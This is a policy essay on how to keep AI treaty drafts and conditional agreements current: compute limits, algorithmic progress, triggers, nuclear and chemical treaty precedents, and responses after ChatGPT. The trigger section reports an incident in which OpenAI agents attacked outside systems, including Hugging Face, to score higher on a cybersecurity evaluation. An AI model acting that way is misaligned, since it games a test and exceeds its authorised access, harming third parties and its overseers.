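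Threefold is at the low end of recent estimates. It comes from a study of models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. The study covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still draws on it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer estimate of about sixfold. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a post from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, includes later stages of training and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

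The highest figure comes from MIRI, the institute that wrote the draft. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published a month after the draft, reported a fall of 16- to 60-fold a year among models from 2023 to 2025, depending on the averaging method. Its forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with a range of 2 to 200.

The table applies these rates to a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column shows how long it would take until a run of 10²² FLOP, the largest the draft allows without approval, could achieve what took 10²⁴ FLOP at the start.

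| Yearly fall in compute needed | Equivalent limit after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 10²² does the work of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (the draft's assumption) | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 6 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 2 years |
| 20-fold | 2 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 years |

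None of these rates is very reliable. Epoch AI explains that developers often keep their training compute secret and that benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so researchers have to fit trend lines to a handful of models. One such line implied a 30,000-fold improvement per year. Still, a drafter who plans for a threefold improvement each year is probably underestimating the pace.

A treaty that caps the scale of AI training might also slow the efficiency gains that make the cap go out of date. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured gain comes from a few methods that work better at larger scales. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, were 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds, limiting scale would also limit efficiency. But the experiments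 stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, far below the draft's limits, and developers could keep improving their training data under a cap. A single invention could also make the limits outdated after years of stability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

Better algorithms also weaken the limit on chip clusters. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, inspectors who now monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s would have to monitor pairs of chips in two years to get the same assurance.

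### Gains that a training limit misses

Since September 2024, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to produce "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the best scores on its capability index have risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. The 2025 draft counts the operations used in reinforcement learning and limits further training of older models to 10²³ FLOP, but this may still allow a lot of training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, so developers could fine-tune any model pre-trained with up to 10²⁵ FLOP without breaking the limit.

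Developers can also get more from a finished model by letting it work longer, or by running many attempts and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing legal thresholds for training compute and finds that none imposes any duty based on the computing used to run a model. Lowering a training limit would not address this gap. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that dangerous amounts of such computing might require large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. But a few chips are enough to run a frontier model at ordinary speed.

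Training on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, is another way around the limit. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute. The 2025 draft counts the compute used to train the new model, but apparently not the compute its teacher uses to generate the training data. The technical body could refuse to approve the technique above 10²² FLOP, but nobody would check below that level.

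Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, is better at helping the small model approach its teacher than overtake it. Under a treaty, gains from distillation would probably run out as small models caught up with the best existing ones. But the available teachers improve every year that governments wait, which raises the level small models could reach.

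### Facts that change while a draft waits

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models, up to mid-2025, that were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 such models by the end of 2028. All such models use at least ten times the training compute the draft would allow. Because the draft would block their successors, each new model adds customers and investors who have a reason to oppose it.

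A limit on training compute can seem too high and too low at the same time. As algorithms improve, developers can train dangerous models with less compute, so the limit has to fall to keep those models banned. But companies find any fixed limit more restrictive each year, because the compute used to train frontier language models grows about fivefold annually.

The European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, has the second problem. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, recommends using such a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which would mean raising it four- or fivefold a year. A treaty drafter who adopted both the EU's number and this method of updating it would further weaken a ban that already weakens over time.

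Changes in chips cause fewer problems for the draft's wording. The H100-equivalent can still serve as a unit after the H100 itself is obsolete, and the draft describes chip factories by what they make rather than by company name, so it would also cover new manufacturers. Falling prices are more of a problem. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year. If that continues, a cluster at the draft's limit, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, will cost about $225,000 in 2027, and many more university labs and small companies will need inspections.

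The draft's permission to keep running existing models may hold up worst over time. Barnett, who helped write the draft, argues that once a dangerous model exists, authorities would have to monitor even the small clusters that could run it. They could not rely on deletion, because the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte and nobody knows how to prove that no copies remain. If a company trains such a model before governments sign, governments will need a different agreement, because lowering the training limit will not fix this one.

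### Parties and institutions

Barnett warns that an agreement built around the United States and China would work less well if AI development spread to more countries, or if fewer countries aligned with either one. Scher and colleagues themselves expect that if only these two countries stopped, the next country would catch up in a couple of years.

Drafters could replace the two names with a rule, such as a council seat for any country that hosts a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity. The membership would then stay current, but each new member would add another veto.

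Outdated names of institutions are easier to fix. Britain has already renamed its AI Safety Institute, but a treaty can refer to whatever body each government designates. This wording cannot ensure, however, that the new body still has the staff or the interest to test for catastrophic risks.

A new leader can undo even a treaty in force. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to ban intermediate-range nuclear missiles indefinitely, but the United States withdrew in 2019. An unsigned draft is easier to abandon, since a new president can drop it without telling anyone.

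### Letting a technical body change the numbers

The usual remedy is to put the numbers in an annex that a smaller body can revise. Under the 2025 draft, the technical body would revise them. The director-general could also make thirty-day emergency changes quickly, but either the United States or China could end such a change by withholding approval. The draft does not specify whether the director-general could then issue the same change again.

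The process for ordinary changes has a less obvious flaw. One article has the technical body "propose" new definitions, while another lets it modify the thresholds subject to a veto. If a change stands until somebody vetoes it, the limit can keep up with the technology, but if both governments must first agree, the old limit stays in place whenever they are busy or quarrelling. Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus as protection against pressure to relax the rules. But a fixed limit gradually becomes less strict as the technology improves, so a government that wants weaker rules only has to do nothing.

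The draft also requires a review conference every three years, though its commentary acknowledges that this may not be often enough. Between conferences, the limit would loosen 27-fold at the draft's own rate and 1,000-fold at Epoch AI's rate.

Officials with the power to update a number will not necessarily do so. The European Commission can revise the AI Act's threshold by itself, without a new law. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Two rival powers would probably take longer to update an agreement, because each could veto the change.

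Erben and colleagues compare several ways to update a compute threshold. One ties the threshold to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of its size. This could not work for a ban, because the largest legal run would be at the limit, so each update would cut the limit tenfold. Erben and colleagues lean towards a permanent expert office that reviews the evidence continuously, although it would need a lot of staff, and companies could time their disclosures to influence it. Under a treaty, such an office would have better data than Epoch AI, since developers would have to declare the compute behind every sizeable run.

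Alternatively, the treaty itself could include a schedule that cuts the limit by two-thirds each year unless the council votes to stop it, so the limit would tighten if governments did nothing. But the schedule would be wrong if progress were faster or slower than expected, and it would make uncomfortably plain how restrictive the agreement would become. After five years the limit would be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, lower than the level at which the draft now starts to require approval.

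Delegation makes that drawback harder to see, because the parties know less about what they are signing when more is left to later decisions. A senator who votes for a limit of 10²⁴ cannot know how the technical body will change it or which research it will later restrict, and an American company could find its main project illegal overnight. A compromise would let the technical body lower the limit by up to tenfold a year and require a formal amendment for anything more. That should be enough at Epoch AI's rate, though not at MIRI's.

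### How the Chemical Weapons Convention updates its lists

Scher and colleagues point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an easier procedure for technical changes than for amendments. A single negative vote at an amendment conference defeats an amendment. Changes to the convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, can go through the easier procedure. A member proposes a change, the director-general evaluates it, and the Executive Council makes a recommendation. If the council recommends the change and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a member objects, the conference of all members decides. Approved changes normally take effect 180 days later.

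Members first used this procedure to change the schedules after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. They agreed in November 2019 to add the Novichok family of agents, and the addition took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. In that time, a compute limit would loosen about twelvefold at the draft's rate and nearly 180-fold at Epoch AI's rate.

The delay did less harm than it might have because Novichoks were already illegal. The convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, listed or not, and the schedules mainly determine what members must declare and inspectors must check. The 2025 draft has a similar structure, with a general ban on developing superintelligence in addition to numerical limits. But no test can yet show that a partly trained model is on its way to superintelligence, whereas a laboratory can identify a nerve agent.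 An AI treaty therefore has to rely more on its numerical limits than the convention does on its schedules, so it matters more when those limits are out of date.

### Limits on what a model can do

An agreement could instead ban models with certain abilities, such as the ability to design a new pathogen. Better algorithms would not weaken this limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer it, but nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do, so inspectors would discover a violation only once the model existed and somebody could copy it. Tests for these abilities would also need replacing constantly, and governments could argue for months about whether a model had failed one.

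Capability limits are more useful as a supplement to compute limits. The technical body could pause a worrying training run, which would catch some models that stay within the compute limit but are too powerful because of algorithmic progress.

### Keeping an unsigned draft current

Amendment clauses have no effect until a treaty is in force, so someone has to keep a waiting draft up to date, which is easy to neglect. Within a month of the 2025 draft's publication, MIRI raised its expected rate of progress from threefold to about 20-fold, but its May 2026 summary repeats the original limits. The researchers may think the margin is still sufficient, but a minister who picked up the text after a disaster would have no way of knowing whether they do.

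A named custodian with a modest budget could keep a draft agreement up to date. Twice a year, a few people would re-estimate algorithmic progress, recalculate the limits, count the models and chip clusters affected, and check that the institutions named in the text still existed. In the six months between revisions, the limits would become outdated by a factor of 1.7 if algorithms improved threefold a year, or 3.2 if they improved tenfold. A reasonable safety margin could cover either.

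Revising a draft often makes officials less likely to use it, because they favor a text they already know and will not reread fifty pages every six months. The custodian would do better to leave the articles unchanged for years at a time and reissue only a single dated page of numbers.

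## Agreements signed in advance that take effect on a trigger

A custodian can keep an unsigned draft up to date, but no government has to act on it. Governments ratify a conditional agreement before a crisis, so when one comes, officials only have to decide whether events have met the agreement's trigger. But this requires governments to agree on their duties while the danger is still hypothetical, which the United States and China have so far had little reason to do.

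### The conditional AI safety treaty

Rebecca Scholefield and two colleagues published the main AI proposal of this kind in March 2025. Scholefield and one of the colleagues, Otto Barten, work at the Existential Risk Observatory, which first proposed the idea in TIME in 2024. The proposal is a list of provisions at the end of a literature review, so someone would still have to draft it as articles that governments could sign.

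Scholefield and colleagues don't specify the treaty's compute threshold. AI safety institutes would set and revise it, and decide how to count the computation. In other proposals in the review, regulation starts at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, so a government could sign without knowing whether the treaty covered a handful of companies or hundreds. Ideally the treaty would also apply to military models. Unlike several other proposals, it would not exempt a joint international laboratory.

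Public and private bodies would both audit developers above the threshold. Public institutes would test each model during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could check whether the developer is secure against theft, has sound procedures for managing risk, and has staff who take those procedures seriously. The institutes could also demand a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risks stay below a set level. If they found an unacceptable risk from loss of control, another malfunction or deliberate misuse, the member states would have to make sure that development paused.

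The proposal is unclear about what happens when the institutes cannot determine whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. It says they "should be convinced" that the model does not, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But it requires a pause only if they determine that the model does, which shifts the burden to the institutes. Current tests cannot settle the question for many advanced models, so a treaty would have to specify who bears the burden of proof.

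Scholefield and colleagues also do not explain how the network would reach a decision. They report that institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in their own countries, and would therefore have to accept one another's results. China has no official institute, although researchers have identified five Chinese bodies that together do similar work. American and Chinese officials would probably each judge their own country's models, so each government would have to trust the other to judge its own leading companies.

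Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that governments may not sign until the public and policymakers see the risk differently, because people often respond only to concrete harm. They want companies to start reporting incidents now, partly to build support. So governments might need a shock before they sign the conditional treaty too, though perhaps a smaller one than they would need to sign a full ban on large training runs.

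### What a trigger has to specify

A usable trigger has to settle what officials measure, who declares the result, what then happens automatically and how it ends.

Dangerous abilities are hard to measure because passing a test for one proves little. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can answer questions about biology cannot necessarily help a novice build a weapon. Righetti would start from evidence that would persuade a sceptical official, such as a controlled trial with non-experts, and design tests from that. Such trials are slow, and more powerful models tend to be available by the time they end. The AI company Anthropic (2026) also found the results ambiguous in an extensive laboratory study of biological risk that it supported.

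Who declares the result matters just as much. A government that has to declare its own company's model dangerous will be tempted to wait. A rival government with that power may use it to slow a competitor. A neutral body avoids both problems but needs access that neither government currently grants.

Drafters also have to decide which developers must pause. The Scholefield proposal would pause only the dangerous model, so its developer would fall behind and would have a strong reason to hide bad results. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, addresses this by having other developers pause too. When a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer pauses certain research and notifies the others, who pause related work. They analyse the dangerous ability, put precautions in place and resume only once they have met certain conditions. A company that reports a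 problem would lose much less ground to its competitors, but one company's failure would interrupt work at all of them, and they might argue about which work was "related".

Scholefield and colleagues give no rule for lifting a pause. If a pause lasted until both the United States and China agreed to end it, either could keep the other's companies idle indefinitely, so neither would sign. Two rivals would probably accept only a pause that expires unless both renew it, which would also guard against emergency powers that outlast their cause. Its main weakness is that either country could end the pause by doing nothing. Drafters could soften this by allowing any developer that fixed the fault and passed a new test to restart early.

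### Four kinds of condition

| Trigger | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | An AI system causes $10 billion of damage | Everyone can see it | It comes after the harm, and governments may dispute the cause |
| Capability | A model can help a novice make a biological weapon | It can come before any harm | Test results are often ambiguous |
| Vote | A council decides that the danger is serious | It can cover dangers that nobody foresaw | Members have to bargain during the crisis |
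| Ratification | The United States and China have both ratified | Neither has to restrain itself alone | One state can block it indefinitely |

An incident in 2026 shows how hard it is to define a triggering event. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, noted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. The incident would not have set off a trigger based on deaths or damage. It would have set off one based on any unauthorised attack by an AI system, but Amodei reports that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, so that trigger would also have halted work repeatedly over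 minor cases.

OpenAI paused for a time without any agreed trigger. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Executives can decide to pause if they are frightened enough, but their competitors have no duty to join them.

A vote avoids the problem of defining a trigger, but it brings back much of the bargaining that a conditional agreement is meant to prevent. Drafters could combine a vote with a triggering event. A defined incident would automatically start a short halt, and the council would have to vote to stop it. If the council deadlocked, the halt would stay in place until it expired.

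### Thirty years of waiting for the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the best-known case of a ratification condition that has failed. The treaty bans its members from carrying out any nuclear explosion, according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026). But it enters into force only 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. These are the states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors.

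India blocked consensus on the treaty in Geneva in August 1996, partly because the list meant the treaty could not take effect for anyone until India ratified it. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later*, 2026). Britain, China and Russia had wanted a long list because they did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test.

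Of the 187 states that have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 178 have ratified it, including 35 of the 44 that must ratify before it can enter into force, according to a declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported in September that the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed but not ratified, and that India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. Indonesia was the last of the 44 to ratify, in February 2012, according to Global Issues' *UN chief appeals for countries to sign nuclear test-ban treaty* (2021). Russia, the ninth missing state, ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, so the treaty is now further from entering into force than it was in 2012.

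Requiring a long list of states to ratify is risky even if nearly all of them are willing. If each of 44 states has a 95% chance of ratifying and they decide independently, the chance that all of them ratify is 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10%. With two states, it is about 90%. Real governments do not decide independently, and this can lower the chance further because each may wait for another to go first. China, for example, is unlikely to ratify a test ban before the United States does.

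The treaty has been useful even though it is not in force. An international system monitors the world for nuclear explosions in real time. There have been fewer than a dozen tests since 1996, and only one country has tested in this century, according to a speaker quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. According to the Peace and Health Blog article, all the signatories comply, but in 2019 American officials said Russia was probably carrying out very small tests. Nobody can demand an on-site inspection to settle such a dispute until the treaty is in force.

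An AI treaty in the same position would probably achieve less. The main nuclear powers had tested their weapons hundreds of times and could maintain them without further explosions, so they gave up fairly little by stopping. AI companies would probably give up more, because they expect their next model to be worth far more than their last.

The test ban also lacks a good fallback. If ratifications are missing, the states that have ratified can hold conferences on how to speed up the process, but they cannot waive the requirement. The 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone also set demanding conditions, but it let each state waive them for itself. It took effect in 1969 among the states that had done so. An AI agreement could require ratification by only the United States and China, and let the countries that had ratified begin sharing incident reports and inspecting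 one another's chips after two years, even if one or both of those two had not joined. The limits on training would take effect only once both had ratified.

### Signing before anyone knows who will lead

One argument for signing early is that governments find it easier to accept a limit before they know which of them it will hurt. Economists call this bargaining behind a veil of uncertainty.

Suppose two countries can race to build a powerful AI or restrain themselves. In a race, the leader gains 4 and the follower loses 8. If both hold back, each gets 0. A country that has a probability p of leading can expect a race to be worth

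4p − 8(1 − p) = 12p − 8.

At even odds, each country expects a payoff of −2 without the agreement and 0 with it, so both sign. Once one of them is clearly ahead, it can get a certain 4 by defecting instead of 0 by complying, so it defects unless it expects a penalty greater than 4. If inspectors have only a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty has to exceed 8 to deter it.

Under this formula, the early bargain can easily fail, because racing is attractive to any country that puts its chance of leading above two-thirds. If American and Chinese officials each put their own country's chance at 70%, both sides expect to gain 0.4 from racing and neither signs, even though the two estimates cannot both be right.

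For AI, part of this uncertainty is already gone, because the United States hosts most of the world's AI computing capacity. But its lead may be too short to rely on. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. A reader commenting on the Existential Risk Observatory's summary of its treaty was more pessimistic, pointing out that dominant countries rarely give up an advantage and that large polluters have resisted meaningful limits on carbon.

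Governments sign a conditional agreement while they are uncertain who will win, but they must carry it out later, when one of them may know that it is winning. If the trigger is a breakthrough by one country, the limit takes effect just when that country has the most to gain from breaking it. Signing early therefore helps only if the penalty for cheating is also in place early. For example, each country could rely on chips or services that the others would cut off if it cheated.

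The follower could also compensate the leader for staying in the agreement. In the example, the follower would lose 8 in a race, so it could offer the leader 6 to hold back. The leader would then have 6 instead of 4, and the follower would lose 6 instead of 8. In practice, the follower might offer market access or a concession in another dispute, but it is hard to imagine either Washington or Beijing offering the other enough.

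An accident could convince the leader that winning the race would also endanger its own people. Its gain of 4 might then shrink or become a loss, and it would need much less persuasion to agree. This is a better reason to expect agreement after a crisis than the hope that fear will make rivals trust each other.

### Conditional promises by AI companies

AI companies have already experimented with conditional commitments. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability, such as helping people make biological weapons. If the company could not do so in time, it would pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of the research institute GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

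Anthropic's policy partly worked. The company developed better filters for dangerous requests to meet the policy's requirements, and it activated the third of its safety levels in May 2025. But on 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy and dropped the commitment to pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective-action problem as the main reason. If one developer stopped while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

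Anthropic's announcement gave further reasons, which also apply to treaties. The thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but it was uncertain whether they had crossed it. The company added the safeguards anyway, but its doubts weakened its case for asking others to act. It had hoped that governments would coordinate by the time models reached the higher levels, but they had moved slowly. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for those levels. Anthropic cited a report from the research organisation RAND that called the highest standard of protection against theft "currently not possible".

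Williams and Freund add that the old trigger discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have brought Anthropic heavy burdens or a pause. An AI treaty would give governments the same incentive not to declare a crossing.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by AI companies worthless. Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use its decision as an excuse. But on balance they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They pointed out that a footnote in the old policy had already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was not matching them, and they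 doubted that it would ever have paused.

Anthropic's old policy began with strict safeguards that it could relax if others fell short, while the new one begins with weaker commitments that it adds to if others do the same. Anthropic promised to delay development where necessary under either of two conditions. The first was strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model could make a strong case for that model's safety. The second was that Anthropic was clearly ahead, in which case the delay would last only as long as its lead. The first condition resembles the test ban's list of 44 states, because a single careless competitor can keep it from being met. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies. By the end of May, it had issued three further versions of the policy, according to a list on its website.

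Anthropic has since become more supportive of a coordinated slowdown. In June it wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules instead of "private companies acting alone" (both reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejected a pause but promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a very weak trigger, since it specifies no test and leaves the decision to Anthropic.

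Anthropic's new waiting period is much clearer. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the delay could grow. The waiting period begins and ends automatically, although Anthropic still decides which models count. It is also very mild. Lifland estimates that maintaining it throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that he was nearly speechless at how inadequate he found it.

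Company policies are an imperfect guide to treaties, because a board can change a policy quickly and has no obligation to competitors to keep it. A state that has ratified a treaty would at least have to withdraw from it or break it openly. But states and companies face the same pressure from rivals and the same difficulty in telling whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic kept the duties it could carry out without competitors doing the same, and dropped the one that might have let them overtake it.

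### When each form is better

A draft is better than a signed agreement when the necessary governments will not sign anything yet, or when nobody can define the trigger well. Limits on dangerous capabilities should stay in draft for now, because if a signed trigger depended on ambiguous tests, governments would argue during a crisis about whether it had been met. A draft also suits rules that depend closely on the state of the technology, since its custodian can change a number without asking anyone.

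Signing an agreement in advance is better when few states have to take part, both sides can observe the trigger, and the duty imposes little burden until it begins. It is also the only form of preparation that makes use of uncertainty about who will lead. Governments can start domestically. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that they define in advance the conditions under which ministers gain crisis powers over AI, subject to democratic accountability. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the US government could order companies to slow down today with almost no preparation, but preparing would make the order cheaper and more effective.

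The two forms also work together. The United States and China could sign a one-page agreement that let either of them call a 30-day halt, no more than once a year, to new training runs at both countries' largest declared sites. Neither could veto the other's call, but the country that called the halt would have to stop too, which would discourage false alarms. Negotiators would spend the month adapting a longer draft to whatever had gone wrong. Either government could still cheat at a hidden site, but a month's lead is worth much less than winning the race, so a fairly small penalty might deter this.

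## What governments adopted after ChatGPT and after the AI incidents of 2026

Governments have not yet tried a conditional agreement on AI, but they have had to respond to two AI surprises. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and millions of people soon used it. In July 2026 the public learned that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into another firm's systems. If Milton Friedman was right that officials in a crisis turn to ideas already in circulation, the measures that followed each surprise should be traceable to earlier ideas.

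Almost any rule resembles an older one, so the test needs definitions. An idea counts as "ready-made" if officials could use an existing text or power unchanged, "adapted" if they changed an older rule or proposal to fit, and "invented" if nothing like it was circulating before the shock.

| Measure | Date | Earlier source of the main idea | Kind | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's ban on ChatGPT | 30 March 2023 | A power in the EU's 2016 data protection law | Ready-made | Ended after four weeks |
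| China's interim measures on generative AI | 10 July 2023 | Chinese rules on algorithms and deepfakes from 2021 and 2022 | Adapted | In force since August 2023 |
| US voluntary commitments | 21 July 2023 | Testing and security practices at technology companies | Adapted | Never became law |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | A 1950 law on defence production, and research on computing power | Adapted | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
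| Bletchley summit and the first AI safety institutes | 1–2 November 2023 | Proposals for governments to test AI themselves | Adapted | Both institutes have new names |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Agreed 9 December 2023 | A 2022 draft by EU governments, and EU law on large online platforms | Adapted | In effect since August 2025 |

### Where the 2023 measures came from

Italy acted first because its data protection authority already had the power it needed. EU law lets such authorities order a company to stop processing personal data, and Italy's had given such an order to the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, in February 2023. Its order to OpenAI cited a recent data leak, the lack of an age check, and doubts about the company's right to collect so much personal information for training. The authority treated ChatGPT as a privacy problem largely because the law it enforced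 covered privacy. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored the service on 28 April after adding a fuller privacy notice, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data.

Chinese regulators published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and final ones in July. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Both requirements came from earlier Chinese rules, which the new rules cite. Regulators had also finished rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared. The April draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate, but the final rules ask providers to take steps to improve accuracy and exempt systems that the public cannot use.

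In the United States, seven companies promised the White House that they would test new models before release, include outsiders in the testing, protect model weights from theft and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Some were already doing much of this, so the commitments gave political standing to existing practice, which helps explain why the companies agreed so quickly.

In Executive Order 14110, President Biden went further, using the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to describe their training plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. Owners of computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s, also had to report them. No known model had reached 10²⁶ operations at the time. The order required only a report, whereas MIRI's draft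 treaty would ban training at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the order's threshold.

The training threshold likely came from *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at AI companies. The paper gave 10²⁶ FLOP as an example of a possible threshold. Researchers had argued for years that governments should monitor computing power, but this number entered the debate only after ChatGPT. Think tanks were also working during the window, and three months was evidently long enough for a new figure to reach officials.

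The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but the declaration imposed no duties. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at about the same time. Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark had proposed in 2021 that governments build their own capacity to measure and monitor AI, and Britain's institute began as a taskforce set up in the spring of 2023. Of the six measures, the institutes come closest to being new, since no government had previously had a body for testing advanced models.

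The EU was already drafting its AI Act when ChatGPT was released. The European Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. National governments agreed on a revised draft with some rules for general-purpose AI on 6 December 2022, only six days after ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT could have had little influence on it. The European Parliament proposed stricter duties in June 2023, and in November France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules with self-regulation.

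The final agreement has two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open models. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP, must also test for dangerous abilities, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. This structure resembles the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, which places extra duties on the largest ones. The compute threshold came six weeks after the American order used the same method. Negotiators therefore drew the rules from several sources, at least one of them very recent.

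### The letter that governments did not follow

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, the letter gathered more than 30,000 signatures and shaped the agenda of the Bletchley summit, but it led to no regulation.

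The letter's less prominent requests included tracking large pools of computing power, marking AI-generated content and having outsiders audit models. Versions of all three appeared in the American measures within eight months. The letter may not have been the reason, since other people were asking for the same things. Governments took up the requests that companies could meet while continuing to train larger models, but not the one that would have stopped that training.

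The failure of the proposed pause suggests that having a proposal ready is not enough. The proposal was simple, well known and available at the right moment, but it lacked a government sponsor and a plan for checking compliance, and the companies it named had strong reasons to oppose it.

### What lasted

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it. A president can issue an executive order, or revoke a predecessor's, without Congress.

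California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", a phrase from Biden's executive order on AI, which had already been revoked. This is one of the clearest cases of copying in AI policy, and it happened without a crisis. Wording that one government has already used is easier to defend than a think tank's proposal, even after a later government has abandoned it.

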